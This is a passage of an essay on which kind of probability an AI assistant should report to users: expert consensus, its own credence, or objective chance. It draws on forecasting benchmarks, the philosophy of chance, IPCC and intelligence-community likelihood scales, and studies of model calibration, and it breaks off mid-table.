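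The result for human forecasters is more relevant. The same correction worked best on the superforecasters' median when d was 1.72. So on these questions, the consensus of some of the world's best forecasters was too close to 50%, and the correction would have raised a consensus of 70% to about 81%.

This is a problem for the view that an assistant should report consensus. If it says 70%, it reports what the experts think but gives the user a worse forecast than it could. If it says 81%, the forecast is better, but the user can't look the number up because no survey contains it. Extremizing also makes the forecast worse when the experts are on the wrong side of 50%, because it moves the forecast further in the wrong direction.

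### Market prices as a consensus

A prediction market's price for an event, read as a probability, is also a consensus. But it weights people by how much money they are willing to risk, and it includes anyone who trades, expert or not.

Prices have two advantages over surveys. Anyone can look them up, and they change quickly. When Elon Musk announced on June 27, 2025, that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, the market's probability of a release by the end of the year jumped to between 95% and 99%. A survey from the week before would have been out of date.

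Language models don't always make good use of a price, as Dominus found with ForecastBench's baseline models. Alur and colleagues, who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, found that the result depends on whether the model can search for news. In their system, several agents search the news separately and each produce a forecast. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among them and runs more searches to settle these, and a final step extremizes the result. They tested versions of the system on 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets:

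| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with price, without search | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, without price | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model's adjustments made the market price less accurate. With search, the model's forecasts were more accurate than the price even when it hadn't seen the price, and they improved further when it had. But the sample was only 76 questions, and these markets may have been easy to beat. The superforecasters' median scored 0.074 on the same questions.

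Alur and colleagues then built a harder test from a popular prediction market. They chose 322 questions about politics, economics and technology, left out thinly traded markets, and asked for a forecast on each question at five dates while it was open, 1,610 forecasts in all. The market scored 0.111 and the AI system 0.126, where lower is better, so a user who had to pick one should have picked the market.

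The system's forecasts still contained information that the market price lacked. Alur and colleagues found that the most accurate weighted average of the two gave about two-thirds of the weight to the market and one-third to the system. The 95% confidence interval for the system's share ran from 12% to 47%. The combination scored 0.106, a little better than the market alone.

With those weights, if the market is at 60% and the system at 90%, the best estimate is:

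0.67 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 0.90 ≈ 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70

If a user asked this system for "the probability", it could reasonably answer 60% (the expert consensus), 90% (its own independent impression) or 70% (the credence it should have after considering both).

On the 76 easier questions, the same method gave most of the weight to the AI system and only 14% to the market. The system scored 0.075 in that comparison with the market price in its prompt, so its forecasts probably already reflected the price. The market's low weight therefore doesn't show that its prices were uninformative.

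### Are the experts still better?

When models were clearly worse forecasters than people, deferring to experts made users better off on average. By late 2026, that was no longer true of every kind of expert.

On the 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues' 2025 system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median was 0.111, where lower is better. On an updated set of 602 questions, the scores were 0.110 and 0.115. These differences are too small to show that either was better. The public's median was much worse, at 0.145 and 0.151. OpenAI's o3, a plain reasoning model, scored 0.122 and 0.126, between the superforecasters and the public.

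The comparison has some weaknesses. The superforecasters' median came from only about eight people per question. They made their forecasts in 2024, before the events, whereas the system made its forecasts afterward, using a search tool that was supposed to hide later news. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained some of it anyway. When they assumed that the system had no skill on the questions with the most suspicious results, its score before the final corrections worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leaks probably don't explain the result.

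Models have improved since then, and OpenAI scheduled o3 for retirement from ChatGPT in August 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models matched superforecasters. This is consistent with the earlier result, though it also relies on old human forecasts.

Markets have done better, since none of the ForecastBench entries that Dominus tested was shown to beat the market price. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues also ran their system on markets that were still open, so the outcomes could not have leaked. On the 64 markets that had closed by August 26, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the difference could easily be luck with so few questions.

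In the same test, the system scored 0.361 when it couldn't search, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. An assistant that answers from memory about current events may therefore be much less accurate than the consensus, even if the same model is as accurate as a superforecaster when it can search.

The argument from accuracy is strongest where there is a heavily traded market or where the assistant hasn't looked anything up. It is now weak when the best AI systems are compared with a panel of superforecasters. But if a system is only as accurate as the panel, a user who hears the panel's number loses no accuracy on average and gets a figure that is easier to check.

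### When there is no usable consensus

Nobody has surveyed experts on whether a particular landlord will return a deposit. An assistant that could report only consensus would have to decline to answer or give the experts' view of a broader question, such as how often landlords return deposits. OpenAI ranks "no answer" below "hedged right answer" but above "hedged wrong answer". An assistant that declines whenever experts have given no view will avoid some wrong answers but withhold many useful ones.

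A defender of consensus can reply that it is worth knowing when experts have no view, and that the assistant can say so and then give its own credence. That is sensible, but the assistant's stated probabilities would then not all mean the same thing.

Consensus can also lag behind the evidence, as it did when the experts hadn't seen the second coin toss, and real surveys can be years old. Market prices are more current, but most questions have no market. OpenAI's guidance favors newer evidence over an established figure in at least one case. If a user asks for Paraguay's population, the assistant should search and give a January 2025 estimate of about 6.97 million. OpenAI counts the 2022 census figure of about 6.11 million as a bad answer because it is probably out of date.

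The Paraguay example also involves a choice of authority, since the newer number comes from the website Worldometer, which processes United Nations data, and the older one from the national census. An assistant must similarly choose which experts to count. If the three experts who say 20% work in a neighboring field and the assistant excludes them, the mean rises from 69% to 90%. It can therefore shift the consensus by 21 points while accurately reporting what each expert thinks, which undermines the argument that reporting consensus limits the assistant's influence.

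Credentials don't determine who should be included in the consensus. The forecasting research that Alur and colleagues summarize found that experts are often poor forecasters even in their own subject, and that skill at forecasting in one area doesn't necessarily transfer to others. For a question about next year's inflation, it isn't obvious whether "the experts" are economists, superforecasters or bond traders. The best approach is to use a group that someone else assembled for another purpose, such as a standing survey panel, and a rule for combining forecasts that the assistant doesn't choose case by case, though someone still has to decide which panel to use.

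The experts may also stop being independent of the assistant. If economists and traders consult AI models before giving their forecasts, or if developers train models on market prices, the consensus will partly consist of the models' earlier forecasts. A user who checks the assistant's number against the experts' median could then be reassured by a match even when both are wrong for the same reason.

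## The case for reporting an estimate of objective chance

In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, a ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of matching all six. Someone who asks an assistant about their odds wants that number. The assistant's opinion or a survey of lottery experts would interest them only as evidence about the draw.

Questions about rain and surgery seem similar. A patient who asks how risky an operation is wants to know about the operation. An assistant that knew almost nothing about it might reasonably have a 50% credence that the patient will have a complication, just as it had a 50% credence in heads before anyone tossed the coin from the bag. A patient who took that 50% for a fact about the operation would be badly misled. On the objective-chance view, an assistant that says "there is a 70% chance" should be estimating something in the world, as the wording suggests.

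Few authors have argued this for AI assistants, so the case comes mostly from philosophy and from how people talk about weather and medical risk. One argument is that chance gives people with different information a common target. If one assistant has seen a coin land heads and another hasn't, their credences of 68% and 50% can both be reasonable, but as estimates of the coin's chance, at least one of them is wrong, and a user has a reason to ask what each is based on.

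People also want to know about chances so that they can change them. A patient may be able to lower the chance of a complication by quitting smoking or choosing another surgeon. An assistant's credence that a complication will occur can fall just because the assistant has read another article, even though the operation is no safer.

### Credence as expected chance

The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), gave the standard account of how credence and chance are related. (He is not the Lewis who defends epistemic modesty.) His Principal Principle says:

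Cr(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

Cr is any reasonable set of credences held before taking in evidence, A is a claim such as "the coin will land heads", and E is any admissible evidence. Evidence is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. If you are certain that a coin is fair, even though it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, your credence in heads on the next toss should still be 50%. David Lewis grants that it may be unreasonable to remain certain after those tosses, but they should affect your prediction only by changing your mind about the chance.

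A report from someone who saw the coin land is inadmissible. If a reliable witness says it landed heads, your credence in heads should be close to 100%, even though the chance just before the toss was 50%. An assistant that has read tonight's lottery results can be nearly certain that a ticket lost and still be right that its chance of winning before the draw was one in 13,983,816.

People are often unsure what the chance is. By the ordinary rules of probability, their credence in A is then an average over the possibilities:

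Cr(A) = the sum, over each x, of Cr(A | the chance of A is x) × Cr(the chance of A is x)

If they have no inadmissible evidence, the Principal Principle lets us replace the first factor with x:

Cr(A) = the sum, over each x, of x × Cr(the chance of A is x)

So a rational credence equals the expected chance, as with the assistant's initial 50% for the coin from the bag.

David Lewis also concludes that the chance of an event at a given time is the credence a reasonable person would have if they knew the whole history of the world up to then and how chances depend on history. This helps explain why anyone would want an estimate of chance. Elga's listener defers to a forecaster who knows more than she does, and chance is like the opinion of a forecaster who knows everything anyone could know in advance. An assistant that estimates the chance is estimating what that forecaster would say.

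### When the risk is probably 5%

A patient asks an assistant about the risk of a complication. Two studies disagree, and the assistant finds one a little more convincing. It has a credence of 60% that the risk is 5% and 40% that it is 30%. The most likely value of the chance is 5%, but the assistant's credence that the patient will have the complication should be:

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15

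Suppose the complication would cost the patient $10,000, and a $1,000 precaution would prevent it. At a risk of 5%, going without the precaution has an expected cost of $500, so the patient would skip it. At 15%, the expected cost is $1,500, so the patient would pay for it.

The patient should use the 15%. Among 100 patients in this position, if the assistant's credences are well calibrated, about 60 face a 5% risk and have 3 complications between them, and about 40 face a 30% risk and have 12. Skipping the precaution costs the group $150,000, and buying it for everyone costs $100,000. A patient who uses the most likely chance ignores the 30% possibility, which accounts for most of the complications.

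But 15% isn't always all the patient needs. Suppose a test could show whether the risk is 5% or 30%. A patient who took it would skip the precaution in the first case and buy it in the second, for an expected cost of:

0.6 × $500 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $700

That is $300 less than buying the precaution without testing, so the test is worth up to $300. If the patient's chance were known to be exactly 15%, the test would be worth nothing. An assistant that says only "15%" therefore leaves out a reason to get tested.

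The possible chances also matter when someone takes the same risk more than once. If a patient must have the operation twice, and the unknown risk is the same each time, the probability of a complication both times is:

0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.30² = 0.0015 + 0.036 = 0.0375

This is 3.75%, higher than the 2.25% (0.15²) that two independent risks of 15% would give, because having one complication is evidence that the patient faces the higher risk.

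This example is awkward for the view that an assistant should report chance. If "an estimate of the chance" means the most likely value, the assistant says 5% and the patient makes a worse decision. If it means the expected value, the assistant says 15%, the same as its credence. The most useful thing the chance view can add is that the risk is probably 5% but could be 30%, which averages out at 15%.

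### Questions that are already settled

Chances change with time. David Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. Their chance of reaching the center by noon might be 42% at first, 26% at 11:30 after some bad luck, and 78% at 11:45. Lewis writes that "what's past is no longer chancy," so if they reach the center at 11:49, the chance becomes 100% and stays there.

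So an assistant can't report an objective chance of 70% for anything that has already happened or failed to happen. The surgeon's patient may have a 70% chance of recovering, but a patient waiting for a diagnosis either has heart disease or doesn't. The chance that they have it is 0 or 1. The assistant can still have a credence of 70%, and the formula for expected chance still works:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

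The result is a number that the chance itself could not be.

Mathematics has the same problem. In *It's all in your head*, Fowlie (2026) describes a computer program that outputs 1 or 0, which might come from a source of randomness or from calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi. Someone who doesn't know how the program works may be equally unsure of the output in both cases, but the digit of pi has no chance of being different. The axioms of probability give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so a credence of 50% that the digit is 1 isn't perfectly rational either, but it is a sensible report from someone who hasn't done the calculation.

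This limit excludes much of what people ask assistants, such as whether an email is a scam, who wrote an unsigned letter, or why a program crashed. It also excludes most cases where an assistant says how confident it is in its own answer. An answer about a country's capital, for example, is already right or wrong when the assistant gives it.

People talk about the "chance" that an email is a scam. The most natural way to read this as a claim about the world is as a frequency, so a 70% chance means that 70% of similar emails are scams. But someone then has to decide which emails count as similar.

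### Which patients to count

Suppose that 8% of all patients who have a certain operation suffer a complication, but the rate is 4% at one hospital and 20% among patients over 80. All three rates are facts about the world, and each could be "the risk" for a patient over 80 at that hospital. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Using the group that resembles her most closely makes the estimate unstable, because such groups are small. If only ten patients over 80 have had the operation at her hospital, and one had a complication, the rate is 10%, but one more complication would have made it 20% and one fewer would have made it zero. If we describe her in enough detail, she is the only member of the group, and there is no rate until after her operation.

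Clinical trials have a similar difficulty. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter discusses a trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 people hospitalized with COVID-19. Among those on mechanical ventilation, the daily risk of death was 29% lower with the drug. The standard analysis falsely assumes that everyone in a group has the same probability of surviving for 28 days. Spiegelhalter thinks the benefit was too large for this to affect the conclusion, and the trial saved hundreds of thousands of lives. But the 29% figure doesn't give an individual patient's risk, because someone must still estimate what that patient's risk would be without the drug. If the drug's effect is the same for everyone, it cuts a daily risk of 1% to 0.71% and a daily risk of 4% to 2.84%.

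Someone who thinks single events have objective chances can reply that there is only one correct probability of a complication for this patient, given everything about her, her surgeon and the hospital, and that the rates for different groups are only evidence about it. This makes the question well defined, but it doesn't provide a way for an assistant to weigh a rate of 4% against one of 20%.

Reporting a credence instead doesn't remove the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every major interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Jonathan Fuller proposes that doctors treat probabilities for individual patients as credences. Devanesan (2023) replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*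 that this misses the real problem, which is deciding which objective considerations to use. An assistant must still weigh the same rates to arrive at a credence of 12%. But a credence can draw on several rates at once, while a reported frequency belongs to one group, which the assistant should name.

### De Finetti's objection

Bruno de Finetti thought objective chance did not exist, so there was nothing to estimate. He opened his *Theory of Probability* (1974) by declaring "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", and he compared belief in objective probability to belief in fairies and witches. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, stresses that de Finetti rejected probability only as a property of the world. De Finetti thought rational people have probabilities in the form of coherent degrees of belief.

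De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, attacked the theory that a probability is the frequency that a result would approach if the trials went on forever. On that theory, if black has a probability of 1/2 at roulette, the wheel can't land on black forever. But an endless run of black is possible, though extremely improbable, and it is as likely as any other exact sequence.

He also argued that the theory makes probability useless for decisions. We only care about a finite number of trials, and changing the results of the first million would not affect the frequency in the infinite series. If infant mortality keeps falling toward zero, its limiting frequency is zero, but an insurance company that used zero as this year's probability would lose money. A defender could require every trial in the series to have the same probability, but that would make the definition circular, because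 the theory was supposed to explain what a single trial's probability is.

De Finetti concluded that a probability is just a person's betting price. Part of the appeal was that we can measure a betting price. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti wanted a concept of probability tied to possible observations, and a person's decisions are observable. The case for chance treats credences as guesses about objective probabilities, and de Finetti denied that too. On measurement, Spiegelhalter notes that we can check a predicted temperature with a thermometer, but there is no "probability-ometer" to check a 70% forecast of rain.

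In reply, David Lewis accepts much of this. He agrees that chance isn't frequency, since a fair coin tossed any number of times could produce any frequency of heads, and concludes that it must be something else. Physicists say that a tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year, whatever anyone believes and whether or not other tritium atoms exist, and he thinks science needs such statements. If philosophers can't explain what makes them true, he writes, "so much the worse for us." This is a reasonable defense of chance in radioactive decay, but a weaker one for a hospital complication, where doctors could manage with frequencies and credences.

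Another reply gives chance a more modest status. In a blog post responding to Spiegelhalter, *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman says that probability doesn't exist in the same sense that straight lines don't. The angles of a triangle drawn on the ground don't add up to exactly 180 degrees because the Earth isn't flat, but geometry is still a good way to describe a field. Probabilities are parts of mathematical models, which we can test against reality and improve. An assistant could then say "the chance is 70%" and mean that the best available model gives 70%. It would also have to say which model it means and whether it trusts that model.

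De Finetti himself gave the most useful reply. Suppose someone thinks the order of results in a long series of coin tosses makes no difference, so that heads, heads, tails is as likely as tails, heads, heads. De Finetti proved that this person must bet and learn as if each toss had the same unknown chance of heads. So even someone who thinks objective chances don't exist can use the assistant's estimate that a patient's risk is 5% with probability 60% and 30% with probability 40%. The two figures describe how they would learn from a long series of similar patients.

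The proof needs a series of similar events, so it gives little support for an objective chance in an election. Spiegelhalter thinks it reasonable to speak of "the" probability for roulette wheels, shuffled cards, lottery balls, gases and genetic inheritance, but not for sports, economics or the weather. Rain is a hard case because forecasters have long records of similar days, but their probabilities also depend on what they know about the atmosphere. Opinions differ even about coins. David Lewis counts a toss as a genuine chance process because air resistance depends partly on the random making and breaking of chemical bonds, while Spiegelhalter thinks randomness at that scale has a negligible effect on everyday events.

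An assistant can report a useful chance for a lottery or a common surgical operation without settling what objective chance is, because a known mechanism or a large set of records supports the number. For an election or a court case, saying "the chance is 70%" suggests a similar basis, which usually doesn't exist.

### Asking models for known chances

Dice are a convenient test of whether language models can report chances, because we can calculate the right answers. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) tests Google's small model Gemma-2-9b on 480 dice events, with set-ups such as five rolls of a four-sided die. It prompts the model for "an intuitive probability judgment", which sounds like a request for a credence, but scores the answer against the true chance. This is reasonable for dice because, if the model is sure that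 the dice are fair, the Principal Principle requires its credence to match the chance.

Asking a model to simulate a coin flip is a different test from asking it for the chance of heads. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat simulated coin flips and dice rolls, and both gave "heads" for every flip and "4" for every roll. Estimating the chance of heads from those flips would give 100%, but a model that always picks heads might still correctly state that the chance is 50%. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) uses the model's internal probabilities for "heads" and "tails" instead of counting sampled flips, because the samples were often unreliable. Neither method shows what the model would tell a user who asked for the chance.

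Real questions are more like a coin whose bias nobody knows. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, evidence about such a coin. Sometimes a model saw the tosses in order, and sometimes only the number of heads and tails. It then estimated how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads. For an observer who starts with no preference among the possible biases and sees k heads in n tosses, the right probability of heads is:

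(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 64 tosses, this gives 26% if a quarter were heads and 74% if three-quarters were, a difference of about 48 points. When the three smallest models were given the tosses in order, their estimates for the two cases differed by only about 1, 10 and 16 points. They generally did better when given the counts. The estimates of one of them, Qwen3-8B, followed the tosses almost perfectly once it had counted the heads in writing. Those of a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, did so without writing out a count.

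Li and colleagues also tested how firmly the nine models held their estimates. If 32 of 64 tosses were heads and 12 of the next 16 are too, the estimate should rise from 50% to about 55%. When the models saw the first 64 tosses in order, they gave them the weight of only 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model. When they saw only the counts, the range was 9 to 151. In this example, a weight of 9 would raise the estimate to 65%, and a weight of 151 would raise it to only 52%. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote down the counts in a reasoning step, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67, but their answers followed the written counts even when those counts were wrong.

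Two models can both give a probability of 50% but differ greatly in how far new evidence would move their estimates. A user who wants an estimate of the chance should also want to know how much evidence supports it. A model that writes out the evidence before answering is more likely to use it properly.

Medical records provide a more practical test. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that patients had particular conditions. In two of the four tasks, on heart disease and diabetes, the reference answer was the share of patients with the same listed characteristics who had the condition. Each group had at least 100 patients. This "known chance" is a frequency for a reference class that the researchers chose. It is also slightly uncertain, because if the true rate is 15%, the rate in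 a group of 100 will typically be off by 3 or 4 percentage points.

Yamin and colleagues mainly tested whether the models' stated probabilities matched their decisions. In a separate conversation, each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If a stated probability includes everything the model has worked out about a patient, also knowing its decision shouldn't help predict who is ill. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained information that the stated probability left out. Using it reduced the squared error of predictions by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, the stronger model.

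They also checked whether the probabilities averaged correctly. If a model estimates that 30% of a group smoke, and that the risk is 20% for smokers and 10% for everyone else, its estimate for the whole group should be 13%. The same kind of averaging turned 5% and 30% into 15%. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the real frequencies, and no language model was consistently best. A patient who hears "15%" therefore can't assume that the assistant averaged the possible risks correctly. The patient could check the arithmetic by asking for the possible risks and how likely each one is.

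## The case for saying which probability is meant

A lottery player wants an objective chance, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a credence, and a journalist writing about a new treatment may want to know what specialists think of it. No single meaning suits all of them, so an assistant could have no default and say each time which kind of probability it means, giving two numbers when two kinds differ.

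Few authors have proposed that AI assistants say which probability they mean. But climate scientists and US intelligence analysts already report likelihood separately from confidence, and OpenAI's rules for ambiguous requests suggest a similar approach. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Model Spec says the model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question if it can. The document also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". These rules are about instructions, not probabilities, but an assistant that silently picks between the experts' average and its own estimate is making the same kind of decision for the user.

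### Five answers about interest rates

Suppose a user asks whether the central bank will cut interest rates next month. In a survey last week, analysts gave a cut an average probability of 70%. This morning's inflation figure was higher than they expected. Taking both into account, the assistant has a credence of 55%. The bank has cut rates at 12 of its last 20 meetings, or 60%.

| Answer | What the user learns |
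|---|---|
| "There is a 70% chance." | A number, but not whose it is or how to check it |
| "Analysts average 70%." | A figure to look up, but nothing about this morning's news |
| "The bank cut rates at 12 of its last 20 meetings." | A frequency to check, and a choice of meetings to dispute |
| "I would say 55%." | The assistant's estimate, but not that analysts disagree with it |
| "Analysts average 70%; I would say 55%, because inflation came in high this morning, after their survey." | Both estimates, and why they differ |

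The user would put off fixing their mortgage rate only if a cut were more than 60% likely. The analysts' figure is above that threshold and the assistant's is not, so if the user hears only one, they could decide without knowing that the other would have led to the opposite choice.

The reason in the last answer is as useful as the second number. If the user knows that the analysts had already seen the inflation figure, they can discard the adjustment and go back to 70%. They can also disagree about its size. Going from 70% to 55% takes the odds of a cut from 7 to 3 down to 11 to 9, which multiplies them by about 0.52. The assistant is therefore treating such a high figure as about half as likely when a cut is coming as when it isn't. A user who thinks three-quarters would be nearer the mark can calculate:

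(7/3) × 0.75 = 1.75, or odds of 1.75 to 1

1.75 / 2.75 ≈ 0.64

That is back above the 60% at which they would wait.

The last answer still leaves it unclear whether the 55% already reflects the analysts' estimates. A user who thinks it doesn't might average the two numbers and get 62.5%, which counts the analysts twice and changes the decision. The assistant can prevent this by adding four words: "Analysts average 70%; taking that into account, I would say 55%."

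### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave its authors a guidance note in 2010 with one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how much the studies and experts agree. Under the note, authors should not treat confidence as a probability, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean 50%.

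The panel's 2021 report used both scales for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. It gave a best estimate of 3°C and a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with "high confidence". "Likely" means a probability of at least 66% that the true value is in the range. "High confidence" is a grade for the evidence and agreement behind that statement.

A numerical confidence in a probability is hard to check against any outcome, but a grade for the evidence doesn't need to match a frequency. For example, an assistant could say that a rate cut is slightly more likely than not, and that its confidence is low because only one new figure has come out since the survey.

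But the likelihood scale doesn't specify which kind of probability it expresses. The panel lets authors derive a likelihood from statistics, climate models or expert judgment, so the same word can mean a frequency in one place and a group's credence in another. An assistant that copied the two scales would still have to say what each likelihood was based on.

### The intelligence community's two scales

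US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which took its present form in 2015. Under the directive, analysts should state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment, meaning their reasoning, the quantity and quality of their sources, and their own understanding of the subject. They should also explain what makes them uncertain and what developments would change their assessment.

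The two organizations' likelihood terms look alike but often mean different things:

| Climate panel | Probability | Intelligence community | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
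| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a probability of 60% "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". An assistant that answers in words would have to say whose scale it is using, or give the number as well.

The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. The climate panel routinely puts both in one sentence, as in its estimate of warming.

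Intelligence reports sometimes identify who holds a judgment too. In January 2017, three agencies published their assessment that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump's chances in the 2016 election. All three agreed with it, the CIA and the FBI with high confidence and the National Security Agency with moderate confidence. A single combined confidence level would have hidden that difference, much as a mean of 69% hides a split between experts at 90% and experts at 20%.

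Some evidence suggests that readers can handle such distinctions. In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divided confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could change the estimate. In a survey experiment, each of the three separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In a second experiment, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty consistently told the three apart when making political forecasts. These participants were shown the distinctions, though, and using distinctions that have been pointed out is easier than noticing a label in passing.

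A less encouraging result comes from six experiments on climate forecasts that gave a range, reported in 2019 by the psychologist Erik Løhre and colleagues. A wide range is more likely to contain the true value than a narrow one, but laypeople more often took it as a sign of uncertainty. A scientist who widens a range to be more confident in it can therefore sound less certain. These readers seem to have used how much the forecaster knew as a clue to how likely the forecast was to be right. The climate panel tries to keep those two things separate.

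### OpenAI's "Express uncertainty" section

The "Express uncertainty" section of OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec lists several kinds of uncertainty, including gaps in the assistant's knowledge, unclear or outdated information, misunderstandings of what the user wants, and future events whose outcome is open. The aim is to tell the user about doubt in ordinary language, as with OpenAI's preference for "I think" over percentages.

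The list gives reasons an assistant might be unsure. If the user asks for a percentage, all of those reasons go into one number. Because the section leaves open what that number stands for, an assistant could answer the mortgage question with 55%, 70% or 60% and follow the guidance equally well.

Later revisions don't appear to settle this. OpenAI's release note for the August 2026 version lists no change to "Express uncertainty". According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements, the October 2026 revision adjusted some default behaviors and retired most detailed style guidance. A preference for conversational hedges could count as style, but the note doesn't specify whether it was retired. Neither note mentions whose probability a requested number should be.

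The October version also made honesty and transparency one of its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An unlabeled 70% taken from the analysts' survey fits that description badly, because it reflects the analysts' uncertainty rather than the model's. Labeling the figure "analysts average 70%" avoids this problem.

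### What models' hedges lack

A label such as "I think" helps only if the model uses it consistently. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary settings. The model was, for example, an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect trying to satisfy an interrogator, or a citizen addressing a monarch.

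In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. How closely their stated confidence matched their accuracy also varied greatly between settings, although the questions were identical. In the worst case across all of Ulmer and colleagues' tests, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 44 percentage points. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are well out of date, so the sizes of these effects may have changed. But whether a trivia answer is right doesn't depend on who is listening, so a hedge that appears only for a monarch is a poor report of the model's credence.

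Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should be "anthropomimetic", meaning that they should imitate some of the ways people communicate uncertainty. Each person tends to use the same expression for about the same level of confidence, and the paper argues that models should too. It also argues that models should adapt to what a user knows and how much risk the user will tolerate, and should explain why they are uncertain. Most of the 53 papers it reviewed had narrower aims. In 61% of them, models expressed confidence as a number, and only 19% tried to fit hedges naturally into the answer.

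Ulmer and colleagues are also wary of numbers, whether in likelihood statements such as "It is 60% certain" or confidence statements such as "I am 60% certain". A language model doesn't know the actual likelihood of most events, so users may take its percentages to be better grounded than they are. They therefore suggest that words may be preferable where precision isn't essential, because vague wording shows that the estimate is rough.

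Saying "probably" instead of giving a number would avoid false precision, but it would hide disagreement, because in the mortgage example the word fits 55%, 60% and 70% equally well. Round numbers are a reasonable compromise. Listeners generally take "50%" as approximate and "52%" as exact, so "I would say 55%" sounds rougher than "54.7%".

Researchers still have trouble explaining why a model gave a particular answer, and Ulmer and colleagues expect its uncertainty to be even harder to explain. The reason an assistant gives after "because" may therefore not be what produced the 55%. The user can still look up this morning's inflation figure and judge whether it is a good reason, but that doesn't confirm that the 55% is the assistant's own credence, as the label "I" implies.

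### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes separating what the evidence supports from what nobody knows when estimating the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". He thinks ignorance matters much more than randomness for such questions, and that a single probability doesn't distinguish the two.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, or 17%, which Lohn calls Belief. Since two sides are blank, at most four of the six could have a star, or 67%, which he calls Plausibility. If you assume the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, or 33%.

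The probability depends on that assumption. If you instead give each unseen side an even chance of having a star, the probability becomes:

1/6 + (3/6 × 1/2) = 5/12 ≈ 42%

Belief and Plausibility stay at 17% and 67% either way, which is a real advantage when nobody can defend one assumption over another.

Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He then calculates a probability by leaving out the ignorance and dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3 again.

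Very different assessments can produce the same probability. In one study, a group worried about AI put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%. If the three numbers in an assessment are the evidence for extinction, the evidence against it and how much remains unknown, 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], where the group thinks it knows everything relevant and the evidence is mostly against extinction. It could also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where the group has almost no evidence either way and extinction is 99.7% plausible. A group of skeptics in the same study said 0.1%, but the two groups might have had equally strong evidence for extinction. If the skeptics' assessment was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they disagreed only about the evidence against extinction and how much remained unknown.

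The remainder also matters when someone combines estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The table gives the combined result, depending on what they mean by the other 85% and 80%:

| Meaning of the remainder | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
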